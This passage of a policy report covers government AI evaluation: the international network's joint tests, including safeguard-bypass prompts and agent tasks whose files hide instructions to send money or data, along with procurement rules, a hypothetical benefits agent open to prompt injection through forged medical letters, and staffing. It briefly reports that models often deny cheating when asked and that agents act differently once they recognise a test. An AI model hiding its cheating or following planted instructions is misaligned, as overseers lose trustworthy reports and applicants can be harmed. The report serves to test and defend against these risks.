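Members also argued about whether to keep the word "safety" in the network's name. The American and British bodies had just dropped it from their own names, and Goo reports that they wanted the network to do the same. The Americans preferred "standards" and the British "security". Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted to keep the old name. At a meeting in San Diego that December, members settled on a name with none of the three words. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* adds that Britain became "Network Coordinator".

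That title belongs to a country rather than a person. This helped because Ilott had already been promoted out of the director's job by the time his term was due to start.

The new name describes the network's work fairly well. Members can agree on how to score a Korean-language answer even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. But if the network only does measurement, each government has to decide alone how bad a result must be before it acts.

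### Ten languages and two models

Singapore's institute led the second joint exercise, which tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

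The full set had 699 prompts: 251 attempts to get past the model's safeguards, 148 about privacy, and 100 each about violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. The national institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, although they translated only part of the set into some languages. Another AI model marked each answer as acceptable or not. Speakers of each language then did the same, and the results use the speakers' judgement wherever the two differed.

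On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. The models did worst on attempts to get past their safeguards, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of these acceptably. On privacy, however, one model's acceptable rate was about 14 per cent lower in English than in its best language.

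These are useful warnings for a government that plans to use a chatbot in several languages, but they don't help it choose between the two models, because Vij and colleagues did not say which model got which score. They also tested each language only once for the main results, though a few repeat runs in English and Japanese gave similar answers.

The hardest problem was agreeing on what counted as a bad answer. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man at a given address. The model explained what a laboratory would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The automatic marker accepted the answer because of that advice, but the human reviewer rejected it because the model had still helped with the test. Automatic markers often made this mistake, and they disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages.

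The translated tests also raised a legal problem. Canadian researchers prepared the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong, but judged the answers under Canadian law. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016. Even a perfect translation would not have fixed this, so whoever designs a joint test has to decide which country's law applies before anyone starts marking.

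### Agents, fraud and broken tools

The third exercise, published in July 2025, moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led a part on hacking.

For the first part, evaluators gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, or about 2,800 runs. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as obtaining a fake passport. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or data to a stranger. A third group was innocent but easy to get wrong, such as posting a set of tweets, one of which contained a password.

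The larger model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller one 23 per cent. Evaluators failed agents for harmful actions, but also for refusing an innocent request or being unable to use their tools, so the smaller model's 77 per cent failure rate does not measure how often it did harm. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of innocent tasks. If an agent fails because it cannot use its tools, a better version that can use them may be more dangerous.

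Differences between the languages are also easy to overinterpret. For a 46 per cent pass rate on 156 tasks, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. Seah and colleagues similarly note that a gap of 2 per cent is about three tasks. They ran each combination of language and model only once.

The automatic markers did worse than in the chatbot exercise. One marker's verdicts differed from the human reviewers' on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23 to 41 per cent. In one case an agent was told to move money out of stolen accounts, and the markers classed the request as innocent. The markers were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the human reviewers. A safety lead therefore can't correct the results by subtracting the same amount in every language, and for now somebody who speaks the language has to read the transcripts.

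Human reviewers disagreed among themselves, for example over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Many of the practical problems came from translating software. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool that had to look it up, the mismatch made the agent fail. Some simulated tools also behaved differently from the real ones. For example, agents kept using GitHub's normal search commands on a simulated version of the code-sharing site that did not support them.

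Realism in tests matters for safety as well as for accuracy. One agent was told to invent an identity and apply for an American social security number. It did so, but described the task as a simulation and advised doing such things ethically. In the English tests, reviewers noticed this sort of awareness at least twice in one model and five times in the other, and attributed much of it to unconvincing tools. If an agent breaks the rules because it has recognised that the people involved aren't real, the test may exaggerate the danger.

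### The same hacking test in three places

For the hacking part, evaluators in Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the same tasks on two open models, labelled E and F. They used 40 professional-level challenges from the Cybench collection and 79 generally easier ones from Intercode. The models got 10 attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each team then changed one setting at a time to see what difference it made.

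The choice of tasks mattered most. Both models did far worse on Cybench than on Intercode, and changing the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect. Doubling the token limit also gained almost nothing, but that probably isn't true of today's models. AISI found in July 2026 that newer models keep solving more hacking tasks with much larger token limits, which Seah and colleagues had warned might happen.

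Temperature affected the two models differently. From the lowest setting to the highest, Model E more than doubled the number of different actions it tried on Intercode, but its average score fell by 39 per cent. Model F hardly changed, possibly because the evaluators had used other settings on it that limited how random it could become. Two institutes could therefore both report testing at a temperature of 1.0 even though their test conditions were quite different.

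Some tasks also contained plain mistakes. The instructions for one task told agents to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and that error caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Another task required a download that the test environment blocked, and both models failed it every time. Evaluators searched the Intercode transcripts for signs of such faults and found them in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. A better model might have worked around some of these faults, but the scores probably understate what both models could do.

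The joint report also contradicts itself about which model got worse at higher temperatures. The detailed results show Model E, but the summary of key findings names Model F. The summary appears to have swapped the labels. An official who read only the summary would have attributed the problem to the wrong model, so a joint report with dozens of contributors needs one person to check the summary against the data.

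The organisers were more interested in how joint testing goes wrong than in the scores, so these faults don't make the exercise a failure. Most of them would have been hard to spot in a single national test, because there would have been no second team to question differences in the results.

### The network in 2026

The network turned these lessons into written guidance in 2026. In February, the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out what network members agreed on and which questions remained open. In July, members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

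The guidance covers choosing a test that fits its purpose, keeping conditions comparable, getting the best performance from a model, and recording what happened. It is meant mainly for independent evaluators, but a safety lead could also copy much of it into a contract with a testing firm, so a small institute would not need to write its own rules. The network's next subject is agents, the area where it had the most trouble in its own exercises.

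The United States remained a member throughout, but its role in the work is less clear than in 2024. The reports on the second and third exercises list nine participants, without the American centre. Japan AI Safety Institute's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* gives a total of ten countries. The tenth may be the United States, since the hacking teams used its version of Cybench. The centre hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025. NIST (2026) said that the consensus reached there reflected much of the centre's work, and promised that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

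Every member presumably does that to some extent, and the American centre knows a great deal about measurement. But most of the leading developers are American, so the other members depend on Washington for more than its methods. When the White House asked developers in September to keep new models from AISI, membership of the network did not help Britain. The Straits Times took the reversal in October as a sign that the administration was softening towards international safety work. The reversal was Washington's decision, and the network had no formal means of requiring it.

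Smaller members would find it harder to get early access to models. Britain could offer developers a large team of evaluators and years of experience. Kenya or Australia has less to offer in return, and would mostly have to wait for a model's release or rely on another member's results. Joint tests on open models let their evaluators build skills in the meantime, but those models are usually some months behind the best.

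Some governments want more oversight than a network can provide. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Such a body's inspectors could use the network's guidance to run tests, but they would also need a legal right to access the model and somebody with the power to stop its release.

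## Safety leads in departments that buy and use AI

Many people will deal with a public service that uses AI when they apply for a benefit, appear in court or see a doctor, but most will never deal with a national AI safety institute. The safety lead in such a service has to assess one product used for one job, such as recommending who should get a benefit.

### The chief AI officer and the governance lead

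A chief AI officer is responsible for getting a department to use AI and for making sure it does so safely. In a large department, a governance lead one level down may do most of the safety work. Britain's Ministry of Justice, which has over 90,000 staff, has designed such a post. According to the undated job description, *Head of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance*, the postholder reports to the Chief AI Officer and belongs to the Government Security Profession, the civil service's career group for security staff.

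The governance lead keeps the ministry's AI risk register, which records what could go wrong and what staff are doing about it. The lead also oversees model testing, checks suppliers and their systems, and publishes reports on how the ministry uses algorithms. If a prison team wanted a tool to summarise officers' notes before a parole hearing, the lead would ask what happens if a summary leaves out a threat, and make sure someone tests for this before the team starts using the tool.

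The job description covers security, bias and data protection in some detail but does not mention alignment. That omission is reasonable for a tool that only writes summaries, but less so for an agent that can send letters or change records. The description also gives the lead no explicit power to stop a launch. The Chief AI Officer's unit develops AI products as well as governing them, so a lead who objects to one of its projects has to persuade their boss. The ministry should let the lead take a serious objection to a senior official outside the unit.

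### The American rules

In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for federal agencies, and it issued two memoranda on AI on 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it.

Both appear to remain in force. The White House list of OMB memoranda, which runs to 24 June 2026, shows no replacement for either, and Homeland Security's latest AI policy still follows parts of M-25-21. OMB added further purchasing rules in December 2025. The most visible change since then is that several departments now call these officials "chief SI officers" under an executive order of September 2026, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The order gives "super intelligence"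 the same legal definition as artificial intelligence, so the officials' duties have not changed.

Every agency must have a chief AI officer, who can be an existing official with significant AI expertise. The officer advises the head of the agency, keeps a public list of its AI uses and sets up the process for deciding which are risky. According to a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, these officers should be "change agents and AI advocates". But the memorandum also requires them to oversee the rules on risk, so they have the same conflict as the unit in London.

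The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, deciding who gets a benefit, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants. If officials think one of these uses does not meet the definition, they must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer, who can overrule them.

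An agency must do seven things for a high-impact use:

- test the system before deployment
- assess its likely effects
- monitor it afterwards
- train the staff who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
- give affected people a way to appeal
- collect feedback from users and the public

A reviewer in the agency who did not help develop the system must comment on the impact assessment, and the person accepting the risk must sign it. OMB encourages agencies to choose a signer accountable for the service itself. At a veterans' hospital, that might be the head of radiology rather than the chief AI officer.

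Small, short pilots are exempt from the seven practices if the chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies should still follow the practices where they can. The exemption lets staff learn from a trial before finishing all the paperwork. But OMB sets no maximum size or length, so a chief AI officer should put an end date on every certificate.

### When a human makes the final decision

Agencies can avoid the seven practices by arguing that a person, not the AI, makes the decision. The federal personnel office encouraged this reasoning for hiring in August 2026. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported the office's conclusion that AI that helps evaluate applicants is usually not high-impact. The office argued that if an official independently reviews the evidence and the AI's reasoning before adopting the result, the official's review is what justifies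 the decision.

This argument is fair if the official really does the review, but an official with 400 applications and an AI-written summary of each may read only the summaries. Quinn Anex-Ries, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objects that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still escape the safeguards. Under OMB's memorandum, a use can count as high-impact with or without human oversight.

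Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI rules, thinks it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Officials would find it harder to argue that a tool falls outside that test, but the test would also cover many trivial uses, such as putting applications in date order.

Some agencies may not have enough staff to check AI's work properly. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Agriculture Department, said at an event that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after staff and budget cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let AI agents work alone only with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. A Customs and Border Protection official at the same event still wanted humans in the loop. A department that can't review AI's work carefully should not use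 human review as a reason to skip the other safeguards.

### How well agencies have complied

The official 2025 inventory lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). It excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. About 12 per cent of the uses, or roughly 430, were high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although the rules presumed they were. Many did so because they thought the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

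Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the seven practices to their high-impact uses or stop them. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and the responses varied widely. Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses and took four others out of service. The Energy Department reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, which exempted them. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither replied nor posted an update.

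These are mostly the agencies' own accounts, and an outside check can find something different. In September, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration found that the agency had no finished AI strategy and had not convened its AI governance board (FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026)). The agency was also testing a model to detect fraud in pandemic loans, which its managers said was not high-impact. The inspector general disagreed and has the better argument, because OMB's list includes both loans and fraud detection. Congress's auditors had already found that the agency published none of the required inventories from 2021 to 2024, as MeriTalk reported.

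### Waivers

A chief AI officer can waive one of the seven practices for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must justify the waiver in writing, renew it every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and, where the law allows, publish a summary. Few agencies had used this power by April 2026. The Energy Department had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos, even though it did not class the tool as high-impact.

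The Department of Homeland Security has since given its chief AI officer a much broader power. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the officer can waive any requirement in the department's directive, including its bans on uses such as improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that the officer could lift a ban without independent review, public notice or an expiry date.

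The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still protect the seven practices. But M-25-21 doesn't list banned uses, so it offers little protection for a ban the department adopted on its own. The department should at least have its privacy office review each waiver and then publish it.

### What suppliers must disclose

M-25-22 tells agencies to favour American AI products and to avoid contracts that make it hard to change supplier. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) added rules requiring language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Suppliers must provide an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. The rules expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

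An agency can also use these documents to judge safety if it says so when it invites bids. But Hickok (2026) criticises the rules for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A supplier's test results are a reasonable starting point, but the department still needs somebody who can tell whether the scores are relevant. Officials told Congress's auditors that they had difficulty finding technical experts to evaluate bids (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, 2026).

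### A hypothetical purchase

Suppose a ministry receives 200,000 applications a year for a disability allowance, and half the applicants qualify. It wants to buy an AI agent that reads applications and medical letters, asks for missing documents and recommends a decision to a caseworker. At present, caseworkers wrongly refuse 3 per cent of the people who qualify.

The ministry could approve the purchase in stages:

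| Approval point | Who decides | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before inviting bids | Head of the allowance | A list of what the agent may do, a threat model and the current error rate |
| Before signing the contract | Purchasing board | The supplier's answers and a short trial on old cases |
| Before a live pilot | Chief AI officer | Full test results and comments from an independent reviewer |
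| Before full use | Head of the allowance, who signs for the risk | Pilot results, including how often caseworkers catch mistakes |
| After each update | Governance lead | Results of a repeat test |

The governance lead should ask the supplier which model the agent uses, who can change it and how much notice of changes the ministry would get. The lead also needs to know which records the agent can open or alter, whether the supplier will train on applicants' data, and whether the ministry will get full logs. A supplier that resells another company's model may not know all the answers. If the supplier can't find out who controls updates, the ministry should probably choose a different bidder.

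The evaluators test the AI system on the ministry's own old applications, which the supplier has never seen. Two experienced caseworkers decide each one again, because the original decision may have been wrong. The sample should include plenty of unusual cases, such as handwritten letters and rare illnesses, and the evaluators should report the results for these cases separately.

The ministry decides in advance that the agent must do better than the present error rate of 3 per cent. In a test on 600 people who qualify, the agent wrongly recommends refusing 12, or 2 per cent. The standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98/600), about 0.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.1 per cent, and the agent has not passed. If the ministry had tested 1,200 people and found 24 mistakes, the upper limit would have been about 2.8 per cent, and the agent would have passed. The ministry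 should therefore fix the sample size before it starts, so that the supplier can't keep asking for more cases until it gets a good result.

Some mistakes are too serious for a threshold of this kind. An applicant could hide text in a medical letter instructing the agent to change someone's bank details. If 300 such attacks all failed in testing, the true success rate could still be about 1 per cent, and a criminal can try many times. Giving the agent no way to change bank details would be safer.

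The pilot should also test the caseworkers who check the agent. The evaluators could put wrong recommendations into a set of practice cases and count how many the caseworkers notice. If they catch half, the agent's 2 per cent error rate would lead to about 1,000 wrong refusals a year, compared with 3,000 now. The ministry would also have to count how often caseworkers overrule correct recommendations. If they catch almost none of the mistakes, the agent is making the decisions in practice, whatever the official procedure is. American agencies could use the same test to settle arguments about the "principal basis" for a decision.

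To monitor the agent, caseworkers who can't see its recommendations decide a random sample of new cases each month, large enough to include 200 people who qualify. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the agent should get about four of them wrong. The ministry could return to manual processing if the agent gets ten or more wrong. That would cause a false alarm in fewer than 1 per cent of months, and would catch a rise to 6 per cent in the first month about three times out of four. The ministry should also watch appeals, though these arrive late and many people wrongly refused never appeal.

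The ministry has to keep the logs long enough to investigate a complaint. In the United States, material from an AI system can be a federal record if officials rely on it to make a decision, according to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*.

OMB expects agencies to reassess a system after a "significant modification", a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Suppliers will be tempted to call most changes minor, so the contract should require them to notify the ministry of every change to the model, its instructions or its tools, and to keep the old version running until the ministry has repeated the evaluations.

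The evaluators should look at which cases changed as well as the total number of mistakes. Suppose the new version corrects 15 of the 24 old mistakes but makes 9 new ones. The total falls to 18, but if all the new mistakes involve people with epilepsy, the ministry should reject the update. The ministry should also replace some of the test cases each time, in case the supplier has learned from them. An urgent security fix can't wait for these checks, so caseworkers would have to process cases without the agent until the test is finished.

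### The Pentagon

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. It runs the Maven Smart System, software built by Palantir that helps commanders combine intelligence and direct operations. The office said its existing programmes would continue unchanged.

The OMB rules on high-impact uses cover the Pentagon, but not AI that is part of a national security system. A tool that screens applicants for civilian jobs would have to meet the rules, but Maven almost certainly would not. For military systems, OMB points to the department's own policies, including its directive on autonomous weapons. A presidential memo in June pushed national security agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely with AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

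Outsiders now have more difficulty finding out who is responsible for these systems. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the office's website, which used to list other senior officials, now names only its head, Cameron Stanley, and Stanley's deputy. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs Maven. An anonymous source told Vincent that the previous director, Colonel Molly Solsbury, had left that post and that several other senior jobs were vacant.

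Readers of the website therefore can't tell who tests the office's systems or who accepts the risk of using them. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, argued that companies, Congress and the troops who use them need to know who is accountable for the tools. Other experts asked the office to publish more.

The Pentagon has good reasons to keep test results secret, since an enemy could exploit a known weakness in Maven. Those reasons apply much less to the name of the official who accepts the risk, especially since the office used to publish this sort of information. It could name the people responsible for testing and for accepting risk without revealing any results. If those jobs are vacant, Congress has even more reason to ask about them.

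### Connecting departments with the national institutes

A department often can't use AISI's tests to answer its question, because the tests measure the most a model can do and the department wants to know how reliably a finished product handles ordinary cases. The product also includes the supplier's instructions, tools and filters, any of which can change how the model behaves. In the hypothetical purchase, even a perfect report on the underlying model would not show how often the agent misreads a doctor's handwriting.

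Some of the institutes' findings are still useful to departments that buy AI. AISI found that models often do not admit to cheating when asked, so a department should check an agent's logs rather than trust its account of its work. The international network has tested agents on files containing hidden instructions, a risk similar to that of a forged medical letter. A governance lead could adapt those tasks instead of inventing new ones.

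An institute could help most by adding a page for buyers to each evaluation. The page would state the model version tested, the tools it had and what a department should check for itself. Departments could run the suggested tests in AISI's Inspect software and add their own cases. When a test result is secret, the institute could still tell a governance lead with the right clearance which uses to avoid. The American centre already helps the federal purchasing agency evaluate models for USAi, so the United States has a route for this kind of advice.

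Departments should also report problems to the institute. If three departments find that the same model invents missing documents, the institute should test for it. OMB already tells agencies to reuse each other's assessments of AI performance, but GAO found that the agencies it spoke to did not regularly collect and share what they had learned from buying AI.

Departments that share test results would need to label them clearly with the use that was tested. Bowman warned that a model reviewed for one mission may be used for another with quite different risks to privacy and civil rights. An agent that passed the disability test might do badly on asylum claims, where a wrong refusal could send someone back to danger. The second department could reuse the test methods and the supplier's answers, but it would have to set its own threshold and test on its own cases.

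## Recruiting, paying and vetting the people

Ministries, regulators and national institutes want officials who understand both AI research and government, but very few people do. Most researchers with detailed knowledge of the best models work for the companies that build them, which can pay several times what a government offers. Citizenship and security rules exclude many who would accept the lower salary.

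### British pay

AISI advertised three senior posts in 2026, on very different terms:

| Post | Salary | Expected service | Who can apply | Clearance in the advert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief Research Officer | £230,000 to £240,000 | 1 year | The usual civil service nationalities, with another route for other foreign candidates | Whatever is "relevant to the role" |
| Director | £100,000 to £162,500 | 3 years | The usual civil service nationalities | Security Check (SC) |
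| Deputy Director, Research Unit | £81,000 to £117,800 | Cover for parental leave | UK nationals only | SC at first, then Developed Vetting (DV) |

The Chief Research Officer's pay range starts £67,500 above the top of the Director's, although the two are equal co-leaders. The likely reason is that a leading AI researcher could work for Google DeepMind, while a good Director might otherwise run another public body. The government also pays 28.97 per cent of salary into a pension, or £66,631 for a Chief Research Officer on £230,000.

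The contract does not set the periods of service, so either co-leader could leave earlier. One year is very short for someone who may need several months to learn how ministers work, but it may attract a scientist who would not give up research for three years.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its other scientists a base salary plus a "technical allowance", an unusual arrangement that lets it pay specialists more without raising civil service grades. The pension contribution covers only the base salary. AISI's *Misuse Red Team* advert, from September 2026, offers up to £145,000, made up of a £74,605 base salary and a £70,395 allowance. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a copy of a 2025 advert, shows the same maximum, so inflation has since reduced its value.

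A scientist at that level earns more than the Deputy Director who helps run the unit. This is sensible because it gives good researchers less financial reason to become managers. AISI also pays well by the standards of British public research. By comparison, in June 2026 The Alan Turing Institute offered £45,505 to £51,465 for a job that required eligibility for DV, the highest of these clearances.

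### Pay at companies, in Brussels and in Washington

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written in autumn 2025, reported that technical workers at top AI companies could easily get seven-figure dollar packages, and that a few got hundreds of millions. At the exchange rate then, £230,000 was about $310,000, less than a third of a $1 million package. The comparison is rough because company packages often include shares, which can lose value.

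The EU's AI Office was offering salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, though its staff pay little tax. In the United States, the main federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, although agencies can pay some specialists outside it. CAISI could not match AI companies' pay even if it were allowed to, because its whole budget of $10 million a year would cover ten people at $1 million each, with nothing left for computing.

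Governments therefore have to offer something besides money. AISI promises researchers early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, freedom to publish and influence over policy. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that it was set up to work like "great startups within government", free of much of the usual bureaucracy. This seems to have worked, since AISI had about 90 technical staff by August 2025, two years after its launch. But early access depends on the developers. If they withhold models, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, AISI loses a chance to test them and becomes less attractive to researchers.

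### Nationality and clearance

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but other staff must meet the civil service nationality rules. For the Chief Research Officer, who leads the institute, AISI offers foreign candidates who don't meet those rules an "alternative appointment route", which needs special approval and may delay their start. It offers no such route for the Deputy Director, one of two deputies who run the Research Unit. A Canadian with the right to work in Britain could therefore apply to be Chief Research Officer but not Deputy Director.

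Vetting excludes more people. Officials may examine a candidate's finances, health and connections abroad, and they need enough UK records to do so. The AI Security Institute says SC usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence and DV at least ten. But in its July 2026 advert, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, it asks for SC and says candidates should normally have lived in the UK for five years. A researcher who moved to the UK three years ago might therefore apply for one SC job and wrongly rule out another.

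The Deputy Director advert also contradicts itself. One part allows the successful candidate to obtain DV after starting, while another requires them to meet the DV standard before appointment. AISI could easily correct this, and should, because a good candidate with other offers may not bother to ask which applies.

A Chief Research Officer recruited from abroad would probably have to wait years for DV. Until then, they might lead the institute's science without seeing intelligence that their own deputies could read. A cleared colleague could tell them which threats to test for without explaining why, but the officer would then be setting priorities without all the facts. Even so, this arrangement is better than excluding most of the world's AI researchers from the post.

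The American rules are stricter. Federal agencies generally hire only US citizens and nationals, and a full security clearance requires citizenship. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign nationals, so CAISI can't recruit some of the people who know the models best.

### How long hiring takes

AISI can choose people fairly quickly. Applications for the Deputy Director's post closed on 15 February 2026, and final interviews were due in the week of 9 March. Vetting takes additional time, and UKSV, the government's vetting agency, does not give applicants exact timescales.

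The search for a Chief Research Officer has been slower, with no appointment announced six months after the advert. AISI may have chosen someone who is still waiting for approval or working out a notice period. If not, the post is still unfilled despite offering the highest salary of the three.

### The EU's hiring problem

Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reported in June, weeks after the office opened, that its senior team lacked only a head of safety and a scientific adviser. Several of its members had come from inside the Commission. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the office, had been an EU official since 1997 (Euronews, 2024). The Commission found policy managers within weeks but took much longer to fill the two posts closest to the science.

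The European Commission first looked for its AI lead scientific adviser among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel, two researchers at a Brussels think tank, objected in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. They argued that the EU institutions were very unlikely to have a suitable AI scientist on staff, and that a weak appointment would make it harder to attract other researchers. The Commission eventually appointed Abate from outside, so the internal search evidently found no one better.

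Overall staffing has grown slowly. When the office opened, the Commission planned for 140 staff, about 80 of whom it still had to recruit. By autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 and wanted another 35 by the end of the year. The 2026 figure of more than 140 met the original target but probably missed the newer one. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put the safety and compliance units at a combined 71 people in August 2026. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had wanted at least 200 in those two units.

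Pay is only one cause. Hiring takes months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and the Commission faces political pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface added that Europe has few AI specialists and that they often prefer the United States, London or Paris to Brussels.

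The European Commission's latest recruitment drive adds jobs but deals with few of these causes. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes about 40 contract posts for 2027, including technology specialists and lawyers. Contracts start at one year and can be extended to a total of six. Applicants need a second EU language, must pass a general EU recruitment test, and have to register in two systems. The Commission then keeps their details in a database until a vacancy arises, and it may cancel the posts if the budget falls short. An engineer with an offer from a developer is unlikely to wait. The Commission would do better to interview specialists first and let them take the general test later.

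The AI Office has also had successes, recruiting 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. Its safety unit attracted Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. At least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025, so the public bodies are competing with each other as well as with companies.

### Hiring from AI companies

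Someone who has helped to train a leading model knows which internal records exist and which questions a company would find hard to answer. An outsider might take a year to learn this. AISI recruited for this knowledge from the beginning. Petropoulos and Reddel report that in under three months it hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies. Jade Leung, for example, had been governance lead at OpenAI (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*).

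The same experience can bias an official's judgement. A former OpenAI employee may accept an old colleague's explanation too readily, or be unfairly hard on the company to prove their independence. If they still own shares, a bad test result could cost them money. A government can order them to sell, although this may be difficult if the company is private. The hope of a later job is probably the hardest problem. It grows as the end of a term approaches, and there may be nothing to declare, because an official can treat a company leniently without having applied to it.

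In the United States, having worked for an AI company has also become a political problem. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that Collin Burns lost the post of CAISI director in April 2026 after the White House realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that Burns had served for four days. A Commerce Department official gave a blander account in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), saying the department had decided to go in another direction while Burns was still completing onboarding.

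If the Post was right, the White House objected late to a work history that anyone could have found on a CV. A government that considers some employers unacceptable should say so before it makes an offer. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, had no such history, but choosing him did not bring stability either, because he soon resigned.

The EU had a dispute over a more direct conflict of interest. In June 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission had made Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, its AI envoy a few weeks after Siemens helped to weaken the AI Act. The Commission replied that Snabe had expertise it lacked and would advise on industry's use of AI, not on regulation (Padova News, *Hagemann Snabe's Influence on EU Policy*). The distinction is fair, since the envoy does not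 judge models. But Snabe may draw on the AI Office's experts, and a company's chair has a much stronger interest in its success than a researcher who has left it.

### Rules on interests and later jobs

**United States.** Federal officials commit a crime if they take part in a specific matter that affects their own finances or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. An ethics rule also normally bars them for a year from cases involving a former employer, unless the agency authorises an exception. After leaving, they may never represent anyone before the government on a specific case they worked on, and senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year. "Special government employees" can keep a private job if they serve no more than 130 days a year. David Sacks advised President Trump on AI under this arrangement, and critics asked how his 130 days could have lasted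 more than a year.

UK civil servants must declare shareholdings that their position could affect, and their department can tell them to sell. For up to two years after leaving, senior officials need permission to take an outside job. The government can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying, but breaking these conditions is not a crime.

**European Union.** Staff must report conflicts of interest, and for two years after leaving they must tell their institution about any new job. If the job relates to their last three years of work and conflicts with the institution's interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. Senior officials usually may not lobby former colleagues for a year after leaving. Under the 2026 recruitment call, conflict-of-interest rules apply to the new contract posts. The European Commission also publishes the interests declared by members of its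 Scientific Panel.

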